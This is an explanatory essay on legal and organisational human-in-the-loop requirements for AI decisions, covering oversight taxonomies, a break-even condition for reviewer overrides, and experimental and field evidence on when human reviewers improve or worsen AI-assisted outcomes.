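# Human-in-the-loop requirements: keeping people in processes that AI can run better alone

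## What a human-in-the-loop requirement is

A law that California's governor signed on 30 September 2026 bars employers from dismissing or disciplining a worker solely on the output of an automated system. Once the law takes effect on 1 July 2027, an employer that relies primarily on such output must first have a person corroborate it, according to the statute's text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026).

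A human-in-the-loop requirement is a legal or organisational rule that a person must take part in a process an AI system could complete alone. In many processes that mix people and software, the person is there because the software cannot do some part of the work, such as making a moral judgement or handling something nobody foresaw when writing the program. These processes need no rule to keep the person, because they would stall without one. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) starts from this ordinary case. It adds that law or morals may call for a person's answer even where a machine seems able to supply one, and that the person's contribution is then moral rather than strictly computational. Human-in-the-loop requirements belong to this second case. An existing rule can also become a human-in-the-loop requirement without being rewritten, as when software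 becomes able to complete a diagnosis that the rule says a doctor must complete.

Under a human-in-the-loop requirement, whoever runs the process cannot choose to remove the human, as they could if the oversight were voluntary. A delivery firm that voluntarily has a dispatcher check its software's routes, for example, can move her to other work as soon as she stops catching mistakes. A requirement can be a law or an organization's own policy. A hospital board may require a radiologist to sign every report. That policy binds the departments under the board, but the board can repeal it when it becomes expensive, which a hospital cannot do with a law.

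In machine learning, "human in the loop" often refers to people who label data or rate outputs while engineers build a model. Chiodo and colleagues exclude that work from their account, which makes sense for requirements too. Someone who labelled scans last year has influenced every diagnosis the model now produces, but she never sees the patient's scan and cannot change what happens to that patient.

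The reviewer is the person the rule places in the process. The task objective is the measured result people use to judge the process, such as the share of correct diagnoses. An override is a reviewer's decision to replace the AI system's output with her own. It is correct if the system's output was wrong and mistaken if that output was right.

### In, on and over the loop

The delivery firm's AI system might plan the day's routes for forty vans. If the dispatcher is *in the loop*, no van leaves until she has approved its route. If she is *on the loop*, the routes go straight to the drivers while she watches the vans on a map, and she can step in when one of them heads for a flooded road. If she is *over the loop*, she sets the aims (every parcel delivered by evening, no driver at the wheel for more than nine hours, a limit on fuel) and checks the overall results at the end of the month, and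 she may do so without ever looking at an individual route.

A person in the loop reviews every route, so a firm that doubles its vans must either double her hours or halve the time she gives to each route. A person on the loop is useful only if she notices trouble while she can still act. A person over the loop can discover that the software keeps sending heavy vans down unsuitable lanes and have somebody fix it, but she cannot correct today's deliveries.

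Terminology varies between authors. Chiodo and colleagues use "human-in-command" for something close to being over the loop, and "human-out-of-the-loop" for a system that runs without direct human intervention. People also use "human in the loop" loosely for every arrangement except the last, so a rule that requires only "human oversight" lets the organisation pick whichever of them costs it least.

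### What the person can change

The reviewer's position determines when she acts, but not how much she can change. Chiodo and colleagues offer a formal taxonomy for that. They borrow the idea of an oracle machine from computability theory, the mathematical study of what programs can and cannot compute. An oracle machine runs like any other program, except that at certain points it sends a question to something outside itself, the oracle, and continues with the answer it receives. In their version, the developer designs the machine, T, and the person supplies the oracle, a function f from questions to answers. The developer has little or no influence over f and must build T to cope with any reasonable answer. The model does not assume that the person answers correctly or would give the same answer twice.

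Chiodo and colleagues call a question to the person a *real query* only if different answers send the computation down different branches, and those branches do not all have the same set of possible outputs. The person also has an emergency stop, which halts the machine with no output, but that halt does not count as a possible output. In one of their examples, a machine tries to guess a whole number n, the sum of two unknown whole numbers m and k. Asking whether m is even rules out no value of n. If the machine then asks whether k is even, the two answers together reveal whether n is odd or even, so the second question is a real query. If the machine had not asked about m, asking about k would have revealed nothing about n. Whether a question is a real query therefore depends on the whole computation, and the number of times a reviewer clicks a button is a poor measure of her influence.

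The taxonomy sorts set-ups by the number of real queries, and its authors illustrate it with a driver who uses route-planning software.

In *trivial monitoring* there are no real queries. The driver enters a start and a destination, the software returns one route, and she can take it or ignore it but not change it. T computes a total function, meaning that it has a definite output for every input, and the output is the same whoever the person is.

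An *endpoint action* has exactly one real query, which comes last, and its answer is the output. (Mathematicians call this a many-one reduction.) The driver now chooses among several routes with labels such as "fastest" or "most fuel efficient". She decides the result, but only from the routes the software offers. Other endpoint set-ups give the person more control, for instance by letting her correct an output instead of picking from a list.

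The deepest involvement, called *involved interaction*, has more than one real query, possibly with no preset limit. This corresponds to a Turing reduction, in which a program may consult its oracle repeatedly and let each answer shape the next question. The person can change the problem itself as well as its answer. For example, the driver types that she wants to visit her sibling. The software prompts her for the day of travel, then the time by which she must arrive, then what she has to bring and who is coming along, with some computation after each reply. It may finish by suggesting a driving route, the train, a date nearer the sibling's birthday, or staying at home because of the weather.

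Chiodo and colleagues deliberately leave out the many intermediate arrangements, one of which shows that two arrangements can be formally equivalent even though a person can use only one of them. Software could ask the driver a fixed set of twenty yes-or-no questions. Formally, that is no richer than a single choice at the end from a list of 2^20 options, one for each combination of answers. Most people can answer twenty questions, but nobody can read a list of more than a million options.

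The taxonomy does not line up with the positions, which a drafter could easily miss. The dispatcher who approves every route before a van leaves is plainly in the loop, but if she can only accept or reject routes, her set-up is trivial monitoring. "Trivial" is a technical term here, and Chiodo and colleagues accept that stopping a machine can be a crucial safety role. The category also fits some decisions badly, such as when a reviewer refuses a dismissal that software has recommended. In the formal model, this is a halt with no output, yet the worker keeps her job, which was the only other possible outcome. When a decision has only two possible outcomes, the power to refuse can amount to an override, and the distinction between trivial monitoring and an endpoint action matters less than it does for route planning.

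A set-up describes what the reviewer could change, but in practice she may change nothing. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Another is that the organisation gives her no time to check. Either can lead to nominal review, in which a person formally reviews outputs but approves them without examining them. Meaningful review is done by someone with the knowledge, information, time and authority to reach a different decision. Chiodo and colleagues cite a similar list from Sterz and colleagues (2024), for whom an effective overseer needs an adequate understanding of the system, the power to intervene, the self-control to act on her own judgement, and intentions that match the purpose of the oversight. The last two are easy to forget when writing a rule, but a reviewer with every formal power may still not want to hold up the queue.

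Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction where possible. They argue that every real query forces the system to show an intermediate step in terms a person can follow, which gives that person a chance to catch a problem before the final output. They also concede that the more often person and machine hand work back and forth, the harder it becomes to establish afterwards whose contribution caused a bad outcome. Their argument seems sound as an account of how much influence a person can have. It does not establish that this influence improves the average result, and they state that optimising average performance is not their focus.

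### Two aims that are easy to confuse

A human-in-the-loop requirement can aim to improve the result or to keep people engaged in the process, whatever that does to the result. The same review can serve both aims. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives an example of the first: software reads a firm's timecards and flags an employee for chronic absence, but the reviewer opens the personnel file and finds that the employee was on protected leave. Better software with access to the leave records would not have made the error, so this reason for having a reviewer would disappear. Senator Jerry McNerney, the California bill's sponsor, also gave a reason of the second kind, which more accurate software would not weaken. "AI must remain a tool controlled by humans, not the other way around," he said in a press release from his office.

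Both aims support the same rule while people are better than the AI system at the task or reliably catch its errors. Once the AI system does the task better, the aims no longer support the same rule. In a hypothetical example, software decides 99 of every 100 cases correctly, and a reviewer working alone would decide 90 correctly. If she never overrides the software, the process scores 99 and she adds nothing. If she substitutes her own answer whenever she disagrees, the process scores 90, the same as without the software. To beat 99, she has to correct the one wrong output and leave the other 99 alone. The pair would then achieve synergy, which means that the person and AI together do better than either would alone. Synergy is a demanding standard in general, but when the AI system is better than the reviewer, it is the minimum needed to justify her role on grounds of results, because any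 pair that beats the software also beats her.

Suppose she fails, and the process scores 95 with her in it. Someone who wanted her there to improve the result should now want her out, or at least in a different role. Someone who wanted to keep people engaged would have to accept the four lost cases. That loss may be too great, particularly if those cases are missed cancers, but the finding does not refute the aim of keeping people engaged as it would refute a claim about accuracy.

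Confusing the aims does practical damage. If a legislature defends a rule on grounds of accuracy when it really cares about control, opponents can easily defeat the rule by measuring accuracy. The opposite mistake protects reviewers who do harm, because supporters can answer every bad measurement with an appeal to human dignity that nobody had made before. The aims also lead to different designs. To improve results, an organisation would send the reviewer only the cases where she is likely to help, which might be very few. If the aim is for a person to take responsibility for every dismissal, she has to see them all.

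Some apparent conflicts between the aims come from a poor measure. The dispatcher who sends a van the long way round so that a customer gets her medicine before the weekend lowers the firm's score for fuel and punctuality. If the task objective had included the parcel's urgency, the same override would have raised the score. Here the reviewer is improving the result in a way the firm doesn't record, and the remedy may be a better task objective. People can also use this explanation as an excuse, so anyone who relies on it should be able to name what the measure leaves out.

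### From a worse result to the need for a rule

Once an AI system does a task better than the people who used to do it, adding a human reviewer may make the measured results worse. Whether it does has to be measured for each process. If it does and oversight is voluntary, the organisation removes the reviewer. By its own goals it is right to, because its results improve and it stops paying for her time.

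A rule that forbids an organisation from removing a human reviewer works against the organisation's interest, so it needs a reason. The organisation, and perhaps its patients or customers, must accept a worse measured result, and they will not be persuaded by the argument that someone has always checked. The rule also needs enforcement, because an organisation can get most of the benefit of removing the reviewer by giving her only twenty seconds for each case, which makes the review nominal. This is hard to see from outside, since nominal and meaningful reviews can both appear in the log as an approval with a name and a time.

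## Testing whether the person improves or worsens the result

To find out whether a reviewer improves or worsens the results, an organisation has to compare three arrangements on the same cases: the person alone, the AI system alone, and the two together. A log of approvals is not enough, because it records the reviewer's decisions but not the results the process would have had without the reviewer.

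The organisation should fix the task objective before anyone has seen a result. Otherwise, someone who dislikes the result can look for a measure that reverses it. The organisation then needs cases whose right answers can be established independently of the reviewer and the AI system, for instance from a later scan, an expert panel or how events turned out. The reviewer and the AI system each decide these cases alone. The reviewer then decides them with the AI system's output, under the conditions the rule would create in practice, including the few minutes available for each case. She needs enough time between rounds to forget the cases, or a comparable reviewer can do the second round.

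Many studies compare a person alone with a person who has AI help, but don't test the AI system alone. They can show that the AI system helps the person, but not whether the person helps the AI system. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews. People were right 55% of the time alone and 69% of the time with AI advice, a gain of 14 points. But the AI system alone was right 73% of the time, so adding people lowered its accuracy by four points. The same experimenters, using the same interface and an AI system of the same accuracy, also asked people to classify pictures of birds. In that experiment, people and the AI system showed synergy, scoring 90% together, compared with 81% for people alone and 73% for the AI system alone.

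*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a careful Swedish trial of breast screening in more than 100,000 women. Screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 under the standard reading by two radiologists, and cut the reading workload by 44%. These results are good reasons to give radiologists the AI system, but they don't show whether the radiologists should stay, because the trial had no group whose scans the AI system read alone.

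Vaccaro and colleagues accept that comparison with the person alone is useful where law or ethics rules out full automation. That is reasonable for a hospital choosing a tool under an existing rule. But the comparison cannot help a legislature decide whether to keep the rule, because it rests on the assumption that full automation is ruled out.

### The break-even rule

For a yes-or-no decision, a little algebra shows when review raises accuracy. Let *p* be the probability that the AI system's output is right. The reviewer overrides a share *c* of the wrong outputs and a share *f* of the right ones. With only two possible answers, overriding a wrong output always produces a right one, and overriding a right output always produces a wrong one. Out of all cases she therefore corrects *c*(1 − *p*) and spoils *f·p*, and the accuracy of the process with her in it is

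*p* + *c*(1 − *p*) − *f·p*.

This exceeds *p* only if *c*(1 − *p*) > *f·p*, which is the same as *p* < *c*/(*c* + *f*).

A hypothetical insurer uses an AI system to decide whether to pay or refuse 10,000 claims a month, and a reviewer checks every decision. She overrides 30% of the wrong decisions and 4% of the right ones. If the AI system is right on 94% of claims, she corrects 180 of its 600 errors but overturns 376 of its 9,400 right decisions, so accuracy falls to 92.04%. If the AI system is right on only 80% of claims, the same reviewer corrects 600 errors and creates 320, so accuracy rises to 82.8%. She lowers accuracy whenever the AI system alone is right on more than 0.30/0.34, or about 88.2%, of claims.

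The reviewer is equally discerning in both cases. She is more than seven times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one, and a manager who watched her work would probably think her good at the job. But when the AI is 94% accurate, right outputs outnumber wrong ones by more than fifteen to one, so she spoils more outputs than she corrects. Even a reviewer who catches every error (*c* = 1) lowers the score once the AI's accuracy, *p*, exceeds 1/(1 + *f*), where *f* is the share of right outputs the reviewer wrongly overrides. For an *f* of 4%, that threshold is about 96%.

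The rule treats *c* and *f* as fixed, but they may change when the AI system does. A better system may leave only errors that are harder to see, or a reviewer may come to trust it and override less. An organisation therefore can't measure *c* and *f* once and use them to calculate the effect of every later version. When a decision has more than two possible answers, a reviewer can replace one wrong answer with another, so *c* should count only the overrides that arrive at the right answer.

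The algebra also reduces the work in part of the test. The reviewer changes the result only when she overrides the AI system's output, so to learn whether she raises or lowers accuracy, an organisation only has to establish the right answer in those cases. If more than half of her overrides were correct, she helped. The insurer's reviewer made 556 overrides at 94%, and checking those is much less work than checking 10,000 claims. This shortcut requires a record of the AI system's original output, and it works only when all errors count equally.

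Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a more general version of this condition. For each case, they record whether the person's initial judgement, the AI system's judgement and the final decision were right. They first assume that when the person and the AI system agree, the final decision is the answer they agree on. Synergy then occurs exactly when the AI system is wrong in most of the disagreements where the person's answer is adopted, and the person is wrong in most of those where the AI system's answer is adopted. If the AI system is more accurate than the person, only the first part needs checking, and it reduces to the condition above, that correct overrides outnumber mistaken ones.

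People sometimes abandon an answer that they and the AI system shared, and the general theorem allows for this. The theorem requires the final decisions to correct more errors than they introduce, compared with both the AI system's outputs and the person's first judgements. Campagner and colleagues also cite earlier proofs that synergy is generally impossible if the final choice depends only on how accurate each party is overall. The reviewer therefore needs some knowledge of the individual case to decide whether to trust the AI system's answer or her own.

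They apply the conditions to seven medical datasets in which clinicians judged a case, saw the output of a real or simulated AI system, and then decided. The last two columns below come from adding up their published counts.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | AI errors corrected | Errors created |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 203 | 249 |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 72 | 102 |
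| Bleeding risk, endoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% | 414 | 702 |
| Bowel inflammation, endoscopy | 78% | 81% | 80% | 339 | 360 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 55 | 25 |
| Ulcerative colitis, endoscopy | 83% | 80% | 84% | 546 | 360 |
| Colorectal lesions, endoscopy | 77% | 73% | 80% | 1,199 | 424 |

Synergy appeared only in the last three rows, which are also the only ones where the clinicians alone did better than the AI system alone. Campagner and colleagues suggest a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI system makes people less willing to correct it. Deference does not fully explain their counts, however. The radiologists reading knee scans corrected 66% of the AI system's errors, while the endoscopists assessing colorectal lesions corrected 42%. But the radiologists also overturned 20% of the correct outputs, against 5.5% for the endoscopists, and lost accuracy by intervening too often.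 The clinicians followed the same order of steps in all seven sets, but the tasks and people differed, and nobody had planned the sets as a controlled comparison. They therefore illustrate the conditions but do less to explain why a given team meets them.

### What the pooled experiments found

To combine experiments that score accuracy, errors or quality on different scales, researchers usually convert the results to a common unit called Hedges' *g*. It is the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average), with a correction for small samples. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a *g* of −0.35 means the pairs of person and AI system scored 3.5 points lower on average than the comparison group. By convention, a *g* of about 0.2 is small and one of about 0.5 is medium.

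Vaccaro and colleagues analyzed 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the person alone, the AI system alone and both together. Across 370 effect sizes, the pairs did better than people alone (*g* = +0.64) but worse than the better of the person or AI system (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). When people alone beat the AI system, the pairs did better than either alone (*g* = +0.46), but when the AI system alone beat people, the pairs did worse than the AI system (*g* = −0.54).

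The type of task also mattered. Pairs showed a loss when choosing among set options (−0.27) and an apparent gain when creating content such as text or images (+0.19), though the gain could not be distinguished from zero. Human-in-the-loop requirements mostly concern decisions, so the −0.27 figure is the relevant one. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI system's input. The results therefore apply to people in the loop and provide little evidence about people on or over it.

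The 2024 review's results varied with the studies' year of publication. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, report that the review found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022–23. A hopeful reading is that newer AI systems or more experienced designers may have been closing the gap.

More recent evidence does not support that hope. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, built a review that updates itself. Software agents search for new papers, screen them, extract the numbers and recalculate the averages. The review covers only generative AI, which produces text, images and the like, and shares almost no studies with the 2024 review. In the run of 26 October 2026, human-AI pairs beat people alone by *g* = 0.53 across 1,955 effect sizes. Only 54 of the 451 experiments also measured the AI alone. Across the 171 effect sizes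 from those experiments, pairs did worse than the better of the person alone or the AI alone (*g* = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18).

Most of the literature cannot detect the harm, and the small part that can shows harm on average. The size of the loss is less certain than its direction. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed eight outlying experiments, the average effect shrank to −0.20. Using the better of two noisy scores as the benchmark also slightly biases the comparison against the pairs, especially when the person and the AI system perform similarly. The 54 experiments may differ from the rest in ways that matter, and people checked the software agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

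The larger limitation for anyone writing a rule is the variation between experiments. About 94% of the spread reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. An average of −0.35 is a good reason to doubt that review helps by default, but an insurer can't use it to predict what will happen in its own claims department. Vaccaro and colleagues also found more synergy where people and AI systems divided the work into separate parts, but they treat this as a possibility to investigate because many features of the experiments varied together.

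### Which error costs more

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial run in late 2023 with 50 American physicians. Half could use OpenAI's language model GPT-4 along with their usual reference sources, and the other half had only the usual sources. Each physician had an hour for up to six written cases, and graders scored the reasoning as well as the diagnosis. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference well within chance.

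GPT-4 is several generations old and the scores are out of date, but the trial still illustrates why the third arrangement belongs in the test. From the physicians' scores alone, a hospital would have concluded that GPT-4 had little to offer in diagnosis. GPT-4's score on its own suggests instead that the physicians failed to benefit from what it could do, which prompted a follow-up trial of a purpose-built workflow, *From Tool to Teammate*. The original result does not extend to all medical work. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians answered questions about managing a patient's care, and those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without.

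The 92% should also be interpreted cautiously. The researchers refined their instructions to GPT-4 over several attempts, while the physicians had to write their own, so the two groups were not using GPT-4 in quite the same way. Clinicians had already selected and summarised the cases, which is a large part of a diagnostician's job. Goh and colleagues warn against reading the trial as support for diagnosis without a physician's oversight.

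A single score can also hide a trade-off between two kinds of error. *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI system that uses ordinary abdominal X-rays to pick out small children who need an ultrasound scan for intussusception, an emergency in which one part of the bowel slides into the next. Three radiologists, two of them trainees, read the X-rays of 158 children, 49 of whom had the condition, first unaided and then again six months later with the AI system's output.

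The AI system alone caught 81.7% of the sick children (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 81.7% of the others (its specificity). The radiologists with AI help caught only 47.6% but cleared 93.0%. Per reading of the whole set, the AI system found about 40 of the 49 sick children and raised about 20 false alarms, while the assisted radiologists found about 23 and raised about 8. Without AI help, the radiologists had caught 49.7% and cleared 77.1%, so they seem to have used the AI system to dismiss suspicions and hardly at all to find cases they had missed.

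Whether the radiologists did harm depends on the measure. The AI system was slightly more accurate overall, at 81.7% against about 79%, but that ranking depends on the mix of cases. Lee and colleagues included every sick child but only a limited number of the others, so 31% of the children in the test had the condition, which is more than an emergency department would see. If the share were 10% and both error rates stayed the same, the assisted radiologists would be right about 88% of the time and the AI system about 82%, although the radiologists would still miss more than half of the sick children. Among 1,000 children in that mix, the radiologists would miss 34 more cases than the AI system but spare 102 children an unnecessary scan.

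The radiologists therefore improve the result only if a missed case is less than about three times as bad as a needless ultrasound. Few parents would accept that ratio, because an untreated child can suffer a perforated bowel. A hospital that wanted fewer false alarms could also try raising the score at which the AI system flags a child, and count how many more cases it missed, before crediting the radiologists with any improvement. With only three readers and 49 sick children, the ratio is imprecise, but the same problem arises elsewhere.

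The break-even rule needs weights for the same reason. Review is worthwhile when the errors it corrects would do more harm in total than the errors it creates. The insurer's reviewer corrects 180 errors and creates 376. If most of the 180 are sick people who would have gone without treatment, and most of the 376 are small overpayments, she may do a great deal of good even though accuracy falls. The reverse is just as possible. An organisation that reports only one accuracy figure can't tell which is happening, so the test should count the two kinds of error separately, and someone should decide how much weight to give each before the results come in.

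### Overrides in courts and firms

Experimental subjects bear few consequences for a bad override. Researchers have also measured overrides by judges and managers working on real cases, although missing outcomes make overrides harder to measure in these cases.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, who decide which defendants go free before trial. For each defendant, the judges see risk scores, calculated from facts such as age and prior arrests, and a recommendation that they may override. By law they may consider only the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or face a new arrest, so their objective is unusually clear for a decision of this kind.

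A strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient one simply because she releases fewer people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with what the algorithm would have achieved at the same release rate. They could not observe that result directly, because the judge detained some of the people the algorithm would have released, and a defendant in jail has no chance to miss court. Leaving these people out biases the comparison. If the judge detains the riskier people among those with low scores, the ones she releases behave better than the whole group would have, and the algorithm looks better than it is.

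The court assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. Angelova and colleagues could therefore use the records of lenient judges to estimate how the people detained by stricter judges would have behaved if released. Without this estimate, the data were consistent with any share of judges doing worse than the algorithm, from none to 98%.

With it, they found that overrides raised misconduct before trial by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than random choice. The other 10% beat the algorithm, apparently because they made better use of information it did not have. The result held when the researchers counted only missed court dates or only new arrests, which makes it less likely that the judges just had a different mix of aims.

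An average can therefore hide a few reviewers who are worth keeping, so an organisation that finds harm overall should break the results down by reviewer before it draws conclusions about review in general. It will need many cases per reviewer to tell skill from luck. Any process that blocks the outcome it is trying to predict, such as lending or hiring, has the same missing-data problem as the bail courts.

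Evidence from hiring points the same way but is less direct. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) followed 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Among managers with similar applicants, the more often a manager seemed to hire against the test's recommendations, the worse the hires were on average. The study compares managers with one another, since no firm let the test decide alone. The result suggests that the extra overrides did harm, but a firm that banned all overrides might also have lost some good ones. Both field studies concern simple statistical tools that were far less capable than current AI systems.

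### How the test can mislead

A three-way test measures performance only on the cases it includes, and an AI system often does worse on others. Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, cite a review in which most radiology algorithms lost some performance on outside data. They also describe classifiers trained on patients of mixed ages that failed on X-rays of children's wrists, where growing bone looks different. Sánchez reports on a sepsis model that hospitals were already using. In an independent check, when the model compared a patient who had sepsis with one who did not, it ranked the patient with sepsis higher only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

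Testing on unrepresentative cases can lead to the wrong conclusion about whether the reviewer helps. Suppose the insurer tests its AI system on last year's routine claims, measures 94% accuracy and removes the reviewer. If a flood then brings in claims of a kind the system has rarely handled, and its accuracy on them drops to 80%, the insurer has removed her just when she would have improved the results. Conversely, researchers who fill a test with difficult cases to get enough errors to study will underestimate the system's usual accuracy and overestimate the reviewer's usefulness. The safest sample is drawn at random from the work the process actually handles, with separate results for groups of cases where performance might differ. Reviewers may also try harder in a test than they do after months of routine work, so the best figures come from normal work.

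The test also doesn't measure any aim that the task objective leaves out, such as a person's responsibility for the decision or something a manager wanted from a new hire besides staying long in the job.

Rare disasters are harder to deal with because they matter to the task objective, yet the test still misses them. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that in fields such as radiology, a few errors may do so much harm that people are worth keeping to prevent them, even if they lower average performance. Suppose an organisation runs its AI system on 10,000 cases and sees no catastrophic failure. If the true failure rate is *q* and the cases are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *q*)^10,000. That chance drops below 5% only when *q* exceeds about 0.03%, so the organisation can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 0.03%, or one case in 3,300. At 10,000 cases a month,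 a rate at that limit would mean about three catastrophic failures every month. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit is three divided by the number of cases without a catastrophic failure, so ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million such cases.

Even this calculation favors the AI system, because it assumes that failures are independent. A software flaw that affects one unusual claim will affect every claim like it, and a test of ten thousand cases with no flood claims provides no information about how the system handles them.

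Supporters of human review tend to overlook that a test without a catastrophe also cannot show whether the reviewer would have stopped one. Her 30% success rate on ordinary errors may not carry over to a failure that nobody has seen before. She may do better if the failure is glaring, or worse if the output looks plausible. An organisation that keeps her for this purpose should say what kind of failure it has in mind and test her on planted examples. At 94% accuracy the insurer's reviewer adds 196 errors a month on balance, so her presence would improve the overall result if she prevented one disaster a month that did more harm than 196 ordinary errors.

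## Why people make a better system worse, and what helps

If reviewers are lowering accuracy, an organisation needs to know why before it changes anything, because fixing one cause can make another worse. For example, if it tells reviewers to trust the AI system more, they will probably make fewer mistaken overrides but let more of the system's errors through.

### Mistaken overrides

The most detailed evidence on why people depart from a better system comes from a study of radiologists reading chest X-rays. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to estimate the probability of each abnormality in past cases, with and without an AI system's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI system used only the X-ray. The researchers compared the radiologists' estimates with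 the combined opinion of five chest specialists.

The AI system alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they saw its predictions, their estimates moved 18% closer to the AI system's but on average became no more accurate. Clinical history did help, bringing their estimates about 4% closer to the specialists' opinion. So the radiologists had useful information that the AI system lacked but combined it badly with the AI system's predictions.

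Agarwal and colleagues describe how a person combines the two with a formula:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(AI evidence) + *d* × log(own odds).

"Own odds" are the odds a radiologist would give without AI help. "AI evidence" is how many times more likely the AI system's prediction is when the abnormality is present than when it is absent. If the two sources are independent, the weights *b* and *d* should both be 1. The radiologists behaved as if *b* were 0.26 and *d* were 0.88.

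Suppose a radiologist would give odds of 4 to 1 against an abnormality, a probability of 20%, and the AI system's prediction is 16 times as likely if the abnormality is present as if it is absent. If her evidence and the AI system's are independent, she should end up at 4 to 1 in favour, a probability of 80%. With the measured weights she ends up at about 38%, so she still thinks the patient is probably healthy. This underweighting keeps her less accurate than the AI system, but it cannot by itself make her worse than she was without AI help.

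Yet the radiologists did get worse on some cases, because they also counted shared information twice. Suppose an abnormality occurs in 10% of patients, and a faint shadow has made a radiologist fairly suspicious. The AI system analyses the same shadow and gives a probability of 30%. Since 30% is well above 10%, she becomes more suspicious. But she had already taken the shadow into account, and such a moderate probability should have reassured her a little. In the data, when the AI system's prediction was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists on average raised their estimates, although correct reasoning would have lowered them. Their losses on these uncertain cases offset their gains on cases where the AI system was confident that nothing was wrong.

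People also underweight information from AI outside medicine. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) analysed data on 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from one of two language models. The participants gave the AI's information 0.285 of the weight it deserved. AI help raised their accuracy by 21 points, but those working with the stronger model, GPT-4o, still did worse than GPT-4o alone.

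The same analysis shows why more trust does not always help. If people ignore the overlap between their evidence and the AI system's, a more capable system can make them less accurate because they count more evidence twice. In the model, this can happen when the person already has more than a fraction 1 − *β*/2 of the AI system's evidence, where *β* is the person's trust in the system. The threshold is 50% at full trust (*β* = 1) and about 86% at the measured trust of 0.285, so distrust gives some protection against double counting. This argument is mostly theoretical, since the overlap in the experiment was small and Kong and colleagues had only a weak measure of people's awareness of it.

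People seem to give AI systems too little weight largely because they overrate their own judgement. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, traced the problem more to this overconfidence than to a low opinion of the AI. The X-ray study fits this explanation, since the radiologists had seen figures on the AI system's performance before they started and only 16% thought it inaccurate. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, re-examined the same 227 radiologists and found that, among those of similar accuracy, those whose confidence best matched their accuracy gained more from AI help. Opinions of the AI also matter. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports that people give AI advice more weight when they believe it is more accurate.

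A reviewer may also want to contribute something of her own. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* suggests that people who are legally and ethically responsible for a decision feel uneasy about simply approving the machine's answer, even when that would give the best results. This is plausible, and a requirement could strengthen the feeling by making the reviewer feel that her contribution matters. But nobody has established how many overrides this unease explains.

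An organisation can spot underweighting by following up the cases in which a reviewer overrode a confident output. If the AI system was usually right, she is giving it too little weight. Double counting shows up in the uncertain cases, where reviewers do worse with the AI system's output than without it. If a reviewer overrides as many outputs after the AI system has greatly improved as she did before, she may be doing so because she wants to contribute, although overconfidence could produce the same record.

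### Automation bias

Reviewers can also follow the AI system into an error they would have avoided alone. In-Mind cites a 2004 mammography study in which radiologists missed cancers after a detection program gave them wrong output.

Automation bias is easy to overestimate, because the cases an AI system gets wrong are often hard for people too. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) reports that clinicians were much less accurate when the AI system was wrong than when it was right. But their accuracy on the cases it got wrong was about the same as that of clinicians without AI help, so many of them may have ignored the bad advice and then struggled with a difficult case. However, clinicians who were not radiologists depended more on the AI system and were more vulnerable to its mistakes.

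*From Tool to Teammate*, a trial of a purpose-built workflow, gives a rough idea of how often AI advice makes doctors' answers worse. In one group, doctors answered a case, saw the AI's opinion and then revised their answer. Their score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. That is a good result for a hospital comparing doctors with and without AI, but the 8% is worrying if a rule relies on doctors to catch the AI's errors, because in those cases the doctor gave up a better answer.

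A reviewer shows automation bias when she does worse on the cases the AI system gets wrong than comparable reviewers who did not see its outputs. A low score on these cases does not establish bias by itself, so an organisation also needs scores from the unaided group, or at least a record of what the reviewer thought before she saw the output.

### Falling effort

A reviewer who expects to find nothing wrong has little reason to look hard. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes the business professor Ethan Mollick on an experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants. According to Mollick, recruiters with a high-quality AI became careless, missed some brilliant applicants and made worse decisions than those with a poorer AI or none. The experiment compared groups of recruiters, so it is stronger evidence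 about how a better tool affects its users than about whether they should have left the decision to the tool.

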